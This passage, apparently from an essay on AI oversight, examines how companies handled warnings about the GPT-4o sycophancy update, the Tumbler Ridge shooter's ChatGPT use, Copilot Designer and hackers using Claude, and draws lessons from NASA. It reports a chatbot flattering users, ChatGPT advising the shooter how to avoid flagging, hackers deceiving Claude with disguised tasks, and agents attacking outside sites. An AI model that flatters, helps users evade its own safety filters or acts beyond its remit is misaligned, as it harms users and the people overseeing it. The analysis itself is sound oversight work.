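Invited investigators may also hear only about the incident they came to study. In September, OpenAI confirmed that another group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, but only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees acknowledged to journalists that they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

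By October 9, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts as they had before. According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), they accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI, which the company denied.

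The public record does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But METR's investigation depended on employees who answered questions and found records during an unusually busy period. If their colleagues believe they could lose their jobs for such work, the next investigators may learn less even with the same formal access.

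## How warnings about AI products in public use were handled

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests. Four other cases involve products already in public use: a ChatGPT update that flattered people, a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting, an image generator at Microsoft, and hackers who used Anthropic's Claude. In each case, employees noticed something wrong and told others. The response depended largely on how much evidence the decision-makers required.

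### GPT-4o's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon began posting conversations in which the model praised terrible ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. This is nearly the same fault as in the medicine example.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to the new version before launch, an informal exercise the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly call it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

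The other evidence, from standard tests and an A/B test, favoured release. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and habits. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold the update back. It released the update, and a week later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

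A larger A/B test would not have helped. If 55% of 10,000 users prefer the new version, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The company can then be confident that most users prefer the new version, but it still doesn't know whether they prefer it because it flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A separate team reading the same figures would probably have reached the same conclusion. The testers' impressions were valuable because they came from a different source.

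The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the testers belonged to a team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the newspaper that the new version had seemed to validate users too readily and do too much to keep them talking. In the A/B test, people who received this version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

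OpenAI acted quickly after the release. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the complaints were public, and users' reactions no longer favoured the update. Reversing the update was also easy, because OpenAI still had the old model and few customers could have come to depend on a version released days earlier.

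OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when those concerns are based on testers' judgement and the A/B test results look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised changes to training and stronger guardrails for honesty.

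TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the company would move its testers, a team of about 14 people called Model Behavior, into the larger group responsible for the later stages of training. The GPT-4o case partly supports this move, because specialists who worked closely with the model sensed a fault that the formal tests missed. But the people deciding on the launch had already received their warning, so working closer to the trainers would not have fixed the step that failed, which was the launch decision. The new rule on blocking launches addresses that decision more directly, provided that the testers can still object to a model their own managers trained.

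### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged her messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. A summary by Fortune (2026) instead attributes that decision to the staff, which would mean the warning never reached OpenAI's leaders, but the Journal's article is clear that it did.

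OpenAI's rule required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, since the attack came eight months later. The rule did not suit someone who might think about violence for a long time before acting.

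There are serious arguments for limiting reports to the police. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Many reports would be false alarms, because plenty of people write violent fiction or describe frightening thoughts to a chatbot. Some users might also stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people it could have encouraged to get help. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist favours openness about how companies make these decisions over more reports to the police.

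CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects to OpenAI setting its own threshold for reporting to the police. Financial institutions are legally required to report transactions linked to money laundering and can't choose their own standard. A legal duty for AI companies would take the decision away from executives who worry about publicity. It could also lead companies to send the police too many reports, because a company that faces a penalty for missing a case has a strong incentive to report doubtful ones.

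### Who overruled the reviewers

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 legal complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled it.

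Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, that Lehane had no part in the original decision, and that public relations was not a factor. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that company leaders rejected the review team's advice. No court has tested either version.

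If Kwon's description also applied in June 2025, the investigators already had something close to independent internal monitoring, since a chief strategy officer does not normally run product launches. They found the account and some of them argued for a referral, but in that case the company did not make one even with a separate reporting line. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators' advice went to people whose job was to protect the company's reputation, which would be a good reason to change who decides on referrals. The two versions point to different remedies.

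Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

### A looser rule and a second account

OpenAI has since relaxed its threshold for referrals. O'Leary said that staff can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

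O'Leary wrote in the letter on February 26, 16 days after the shooting, that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of the work seems to have come before the attack. If staff had then looked again at the most worrying accounts they had already banned, they might have referred this one in time. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would re-examine old cases under the new standards. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

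Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but found this account only after police released her name. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the magazine Mother Jones reviewed large parts of both accounts and reported that ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the earlier messages and suggested presenting violent content as fiction to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI has not answered the magazine's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

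A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. They might have done more if they had known about her ChatGPT messages, or they might only have added the messages to their existing file.

Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company asked a federal judge in California on November 18 to dismiss all 41 cases. OpenAI argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar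 role for some users. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist.

Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in the spring for not alerting the police. OpenAI nevertheless fought to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On December 3 a U.S. judge ordered their release on December 8, except for parts such as advice on making weapons.

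### An engineer goes outside Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time, though he did not work on it. In late 2023 he thought he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used. He reported this inside Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. In mid-December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He later said that Microsoft's lawyers had told him to delete the letter, which he did.

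In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. On March 6 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. By then his complaint was broader. He said ordinary requests could produce violent and sexualised images. He said Microsoft should withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone. CNBC reproduced some of the images.

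Microsoft replied that it had investigated. In January it said the technique Jones reported did not get past the filters in its own image products, and OpenAI said the technique did not defeat its safety systems either. In March Microsoft added that it had arranged for Jones to meet product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI, and that employees should use its internal channels so it could check their concerns.

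Within days of the March letters, and about 14 weeks after Jones's first report, CNBC found that Copilot had begun to block some of the prompts he had complained about. The timing suggests that publicity helped, but Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its controls, and the tool stayed on the market.

Jones was more independent than most monitors because no manager of Copilot Designer controlled his job, but he had no formal role in judging the product. He told CNBC that the team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and had resources to investigate only the worst. A report from an engineer in another department had to compete with these messages for the team's attention. Taking his report outside the company got it attention but led to a dispute with Microsoft's lawyers.

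### Anthropic and the hackers using Claude

Anthropic acted on a warning about a released product in 2025. In mid-September, its threat intelligence staff, who look for misuse of its models, noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. According to Anthropic's report that November, hackers whom the company believes worked for the Chinese state had divided their attacks into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its defences. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

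Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its tools for detecting similar attacks. The report does not say who approved these steps or whether anyone argued against them, so it tells us little about Anthropic's reporting lines. The account is also Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details they needed to check it.

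Anthropic had an easier decision than OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Anthropic's investigators could see attacks in progress, while OpenAI's reviewers had to guess what a troubled person might do. Telling a company that hackers are attacking it helps the company, whereas reporting a user to the police can seriously harm the user if the suspicion is wrong. Anthropic also did not have to withdraw a product. Its response shows that a company can act on its own monitoring within days, but gives little indication of how it would treat a warning that threatened a launch.

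### Where the warnings stopped

| Warning | Who raised it, and with whom | Grounds for the decision | Where it stopped | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, before release | Expert testers, with those deciding on the launch | Test users liked the update | Action | Nothing until after release |
| GPT-4o, after release | Users and staff, with OpenAI | The model was clearly misbehaving | It did not stop | OpenAI restored the old version within five days of starting the release |
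| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Reviewers, with OpenAI's leaders | No credible and imminent planning | Action, beyond a ban | OpenAI loosened its criteria over the following months |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Nobody, as far as is known | None | Noticing, apparently | OpenAI found the account after the shooting |
| Copilot Designer | An engineer outside the team, with Microsoft, OpenAI and then officials | The reported technique did not beat the filters | Action, in part | Microsoft blocked some prompts after about 14 weeks |
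| Hackers using Claude | Anthropic's threat intelligence staff; the decision-maker is unknown | Attacks were in progress | It did not stop | Anthropic banned accounts and notified victims over ten days |

None of these warnings clearly failed to reach leaders, although the main reason for giving monitors a separate reporting line is that people may be afraid to pass on bad news. The employees' emails before the Hugging Face intrusion also reached executives. But public cases probably understate how often warnings never reach leaders and exaggerate how often leaders reject them. When a reviewer tells a manager about a problem and the manager drops it, perhaps two people know, and neither has much reason to tell a journalist. A dispute among a dozen employees is more likely to become public because it leaves messages and witnesses.

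### What the public record leaves out

Ignored warnings usually become public after something terrible happens, when reporters and lawyers search for anyone who saw it coming. Nobody searches the same way for warnings that a company rightly dismissed, and a company that fixes a fault may never mention it.

A single scandal can be a misleading guide to how a company handles warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that two AI companies each receive 200 warnings a year, of which 20 are real, and that every real warning they ignore leads to a public scandal. The careful company acts on 18 of the real warnings and has two scandals, while the careless one acts on 10 and has 10. Every scandal at both companies will involve employees who warned their leaders and were ignored, so studying one in detail would not show which kind of company it came from.

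Counting scandals would not settle the matter either. At a third company, staff are so afraid of their managers that they report only two of the 20 real problems, and the managers ignore both. This company has two cases of ignored warnings, as many as the careful company, plus 18 disasters that nobody seems to have predicted. Outsiders would need to know how many warnings each company received and how it handled them, but companies rarely publish this information.

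Hindsight makes the remaining cases harder to judge. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely, even though he asked them to judge as if they did not know.

Readers could also confuse what people knew at different times in the Tumbler Ridge case. Much of the most disturbing material in the press comes from the second account, which Van Rootselaar opened after the ban, so the employees who argued in June 2025 could not have read it. When the court releases the conversations, readers can judge the decision more fairly if they separate the messages that existed in June 2025 from the later ones.

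Some of OpenAI's reviewers wanted to call the police before anyone had died, and some of its testers disliked the GPT-4o update before any user had complained, so at least some people saw the danger without the benefit of hindsight. That doesn't prove the people who disagreed with them were careless, because the testers may also have disliked updates that turned out to be harmless, and the reviewers may also have worried about users who never hurt anyone.

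## What else decides whether a warning is acted on

A reporting line determines who hears a warning. OpenAI's leaders heard several of the warnings described above and decided not to act, so other things must matter too. They include who pays for the monitoring, what the monitors can stop, whether anyone has to respond to them, and whether staff can bypass a manager who won't listen. All of these played a part when NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

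### Three requests for a photograph

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, but they never got the pictures. The foam had broken the wing's heat protection, and on February 1 the shuttle came apart during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

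The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three requests for images. The head of the group that reviewed launch film asked a Shuttle manager for them on January 17. On January 21 a manager at the main contractor telephoned another Shuttle manager. The same day, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own department. By the next morning the two Shuttle managers had contacted the military, which began to prepare.

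Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then asked four colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked Rocha's team, even though it was analysing the strike. She also doubted that the pictures would show much, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good they could be.

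Rocha's team then learned that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011), a case study for training managers, explains that the team could not meet this test because it had to show how bad the damage was before it could get the pictures it needed to find out. Rocha drafted an email in which he called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his managers of NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He never sent it, and said later that he did not want to jump the chain of command.

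Rocha's department was outside the Shuttle programme, so he already had a separate reporting line, and it worked against him. Shuttle managers took a request that came through his department as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, also worked outside the programme, but when a colleague raised the pictures with him, he said he would defer to Shuttle managers. An AI company could repeat this mistake by giving its monitors their own vice-president but no place in the meeting where it decides what happens to the model.

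### Who pays for the monitoring

In 2003 the Shuttle programme was still paying for much of the safety work at NASA's centres, so it decided how much its own work was checked. Congress's auditors had objected to this in 1990, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had never centralised the funding. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters on safety at the same time, and organised a pre-launch review that partly covered their own work.

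The safety offices were short of staff and could do little analysis of their own, so in meetings they could only accept the programme's figures or argue with people who knew more. Safety staff sat in on meetings of Rocha's team and of the mission's managers, but the investigators found them largely silent.

Who paid people does not predict very well who spoke up, though. Some of those who pressed for pictures worked for contractors that depended on the Shuttle programme, while O'Connor, at headquarters, deferred to the programme. Independent funding may help more by letting people do their own analysis than by making them brave. A safety office with its own specialists might have noticed that the software Rocha's team used to predict damage had been tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

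At an AI company, the equivalent is often computing power. Suppose the head of a product pays for its monitoring and, to save money, has the classifier read only one conversation in ten. In the earlier comparison of an old and a new model, separate monitors needed about a week to confirm that serious conversations had doubled. With the smaller sample they would need about ten weeks, even if nobody tried to silence them. The board could prevent this by fixing the monitoring budget each year as a share of the product's computing costs. But boards cut budgets too, and monitors who spend someone else's money have less reason to notice waste.

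### What became of NASA's independent authority

The accident board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the Shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. That would have changed the argument over the foam, because Shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as familiar events.

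NASA adopted much of this at first. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists among the reforms an independently funded authority and a chief safety officer with financial independence and direct control of the Shuttle's safety staff. NASA gave "warrants" to respected engineers, each responsible for the requirements for one system or technical field. These engineers ranked equal to programme managers on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disputes between them.

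In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began moving the authority back into its existing engineering departments and dropped the word "independent" from its name. The engineers still answered to the heads of NASA's centres rather than to programme managers. The move kept them close to the work but gave up some of the separation that the board had wanted.

The appeal process was tested that same year, when the Shuttle programme decided to launch STS-121 although engineers were still worried about foam. The engineering and safety side appealed until the dispute reached Griffin, the administrator. He let the launch go ahead, and the crew came home safely. In a column carried by NASA (2013), Griffin says that the process "worked well". The appeal got the disagreement to the top in time, which nobody managed for Columbia. But it also left the decision with someone who wanted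 the Shuttle flying again, and one safe landing is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

NASA's technical authority was still struggling to be heard in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters while taking two astronauts to the International Space Station. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the agency's finding that its technical authorities felt "undervalued or ignored". It took NASA's formal governance process to ensure further analysis before anyone decided how to bring the crew home.

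NASA brought the capsule back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one for part of the steering, and losing that one would have killed anyone on board, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). So the technical authorities' objections probably did some good, but only after a process that one participant called the ugliest they had worked in. As with Columbia, some staff felt that they had to prove the craft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The technical authorities also hadn't stopped the launch, though thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights.

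NASA's outside safety advisers still count technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, they want it to have independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and steady support from leaders. A new reporting line would help mainly with independence.

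### Advice, veto, automatic pause or a duty to answer

Companies can give monitors several kinds of power over a released model, and each has its own cost.

| Power | What happens when monitors object | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The head of product decides and need not reply | A manager can ignore it without leaving a trace |
| Veto | The model stays restricted until the monitors agree | Builders leave safety to the monitors, who take the blame for delays and for harm they missed |
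| Automatic pause | Software restricts the model when alerts pass a threshold | False alarms, and people who set it off on purpose |
| Written reply by a deadline, copied to the board | The head of product must accept the advice or explain why not | Delay, and replies that say nothing |

Advice is easy to give and leaves the decision with someone who can weigh a model's benefits. It works when that person would be embarrassed to ignore it. Otherwise it may achieve little, as O'Connor's deference shows, because an adviser who expects to be overruled may not bother to give it.

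A veto lets a safety office act on its own warning. In 2002, the year before the Columbia accident, a task force suggested that NASA give an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch. The accident's investigators thought the idea imperfect, but they wanted an independent body with the power to halt preparations or to intervene after launch.

When monitors have a veto, other people start to treat their silence as approval. Something like this happened during Columbia's flight even without a veto. Someone called the safety desk to ask whether any safety staff had been involved in judging the foam strike harmless and was told, according to the log, that a safety engineer had been involved and had agreed. The answer was true, but it made a weak analysis look independently checked. The builders of an AI model could come to rely on the monitors in the same way and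 test less carefully themselves. The monitors may also save their veto for emergencies, because every use of it makes enemies.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a step towards an automatic pause, but the threshold for a pause is hard to set. Suppose reviewers normally confirm 10 serious conversations a day, and a fault doubles that to 20. The daily count also varies by chance when nothing is wrong, so a high count doesn't always mean there is a fault.

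| The model pauses when a day's count reaches | Needless pauses a year | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 30 | 90% |
| 20 | About 1 | 53% |

The higher threshold is clearly better here, because it usually catches the fault by the second day and avoids a needless pause every couple of weeks. Real traffic would cause more false alarms than this, since one news story can prompt hundreds of people to ask the same question. A rival or a prankster could also flood the chatbot with alarming messages to shut it down. So it makes sense to automate only mild restrictions, such as going back to last week's version, and leave full withdrawal to people.

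Of the four powers, a duty to reply in writing would probably have helped most with Columbia. Its main benefit is that the person who raised the warning can correct the reason given. If Ham had been required to tell Rocha's team in writing that NASA had cancelled the request because nobody had a requirement for pictures, the engineers could have replied that they had one. Instead they took the cancellation as a final refusal. An earlier email from Rocha, asking whether the crew would inspect the wing, got no reply.

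Replies can turn into form letters, especially if managers receive too many warnings. If a careful reply takes half a day, two formal warnings a week will take up one day of a manager's time, while ten would take the whole week. Company lawyers may also dislike the rule, because a victim's lawyer would look for a written refusal. The fear of creating such evidence might encourage managers to act, or it might lead them to settle things by telephone before anyone issues a formal warning. Copying the reply to the board makes it harder to hide, provided somebody on the board reads it.

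### Getting round a manager

A bypass channel is for people who, like Rocha, have written the email but can't bring themselves to send it. The largest study of such channels suggests that companies should want people to use them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than 1.2 million records of reports that employees of American listed companies had made through hotlines and websites run by NAVEX, which sells such systems. In a 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they reported that companies whose staff used the system one standard deviation more went on to have 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

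This is good evidence against the common assumption that a busy hotline means a bad company. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm because, as with the banks, good management may account for both the reports and the better results. Many of the reports also concern matters such as harassment, so the findings may not apply to reports about dangerous products.

England's health service has tried putting a person in this role. After a 2015 review of whistleblowing, every NHS trust had to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whom staff can approach if they can't or won't go to their manager. Guardians pass concerns to someone who can act, and can go to the chief executive and the board. They handled more than 38,000 cases in 2024–25, up from about 32,000 the year before. Fewer than one in five involved patient safety, and complaints about colleagues' behaviour were much more common.

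The rise may mean that staff trust the guardians more or that they have more to complain about. In the 2024 NHS staff survey, about 62% of staff said they felt safe raising concerns, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address them. Guardians can take a warning to the top of their organisation, but they cannot make anyone act on it. Aled Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts. They found in 2022 that the job varied widely between trusts and that many guardians had too little time for it.

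Guardians remain in their roles, but in 2025 the government decided to close the National Guardian's Office, which had trained and advised them. If NHS England takes over that work, guardians may find it harder to criticise the health service's leaders.

American law on AI whistleblowers is new and narrow. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. If they can show that a report contributed to the company punishing them, the company has to prove that it would have punished them anyway.

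The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter. This is a weak duty to answer, since the company must share the progress of its investigation but doesn't have to explain its decision.

In the medicine example, SB 53 would probably not protect someone who reported only that the chatbot was misleading patients. A few deaths would fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and an engineer on the product team might not count as a covered employee. Other California laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a chatbot flattering a patient may not be illegal.

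The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader. Senator Charles Grassley, who once wanted a separate centre for drug safety, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company broke no law. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated, and could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

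These laws protect the person who gives a warning, but they don't require the person who receives it to act. They may still make other arrangements work better, because a monitor who knows that the law forbids retaliation has one less reason to soften a report.

### One alert, from start to finish

A company could combine these powers so that each makes up for a weakness in another. Suppose it updates its chatbot on a Monday. At 10:00 on Tuesday, a classifier flags a conversation in which the model congratulates someone with epilepsy for stopping their medication. The alert goes simultaneously to the on-call engineer on the team that shipped the update and to the duty monitor in a separate department. Both can see the conversation, the logs and the list of recent changes.

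The engineer goes first and has until 14:00. In a comparison on 50 similar messages, the new version agrees with 18 of the users and the old version with 2, so the update is clearly the cause. But the engineer also knows that the update made the model kinder to people in distress, and labels the problem a tone issue to fix in next week's release.

Meanwhile, the duty monitor searches the logs, finds 11 similar conversations since Monday, and rates the problem as severe. The monitor does this without seeing the engineer's rating, so as not to be swayed by it. Because the two disagree, the monitor can't simply close the case, but can either escalate it to the head of product and wait, or pause the update first. At 15:00 the monitor pauses the update, which puts every user back on last week's version for up to 72 hours. The monitor needs nobody's consent to do this, and a pause so soon after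 release causes fairly little disruption. The decision would need more thought if the update had also closed a security hole.

The head of product now has until 15:00 on Wednesday to accept the pause or object in writing, with a copy to the board's risk committee. If no reply arrives, the old version stays in use until one does. If the head of product objects and the head of monitoring still wants the pause, the chief executive decides and sends written reasons to the committee. The update can return only when the engineer and the monitor have approved a fix and tried it on the saved conversations.

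Every three months, outside reviewers draw a random sample from the complete list of closed cases, including those that both teams dismissed. Ideally, the company doesn't pay the reviewers, and they need better access than some evaluators now get. They check whether the ratings were reasonable, how long each step took, and whether managers answered on time, and then publish the totals. If the company wrongly dismissed serious cases, and these made up 2% of the closed cases, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If they made up only 0.2%, the chance would be about one in four, so finding none in the sample would not rule out rare mistakes.

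The design can still fail at every stage:

- The classifier may miss the conversation, perhaps because the user wrote in Welsh or never named the medicine. Both teams depend on it, so neither would know. Reading some unflagged conversations at random and taking complaints from the public would catch part of what it misses.
- The engineer may stop looking hard at alerts, on the grounds that the monitor will check them anyway.
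- The monitor may defer to the engineer, as O'Connor deferred to the Shuttle's managers, or may lack the knowledge to disagree. A history of needless pauses would make deferring more tempting.
- The monitor's own manager may say quietly that this is a bad week for a pause. The monitor could then use a bypass channel to the risk committee, but would have to be willing to.
- The chief executive may overrule the monitor, and the committee may read the reasons and let the decision stand.

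Only outsiders can do much about the last of these, and they might not see the case for three months. The company could agree that whenever the chief executive overrules a monitor, it will send them the decision the same day. They still couldn't switch the update off, but the chief executive would decide knowing that outsiders would soon read the reasons.
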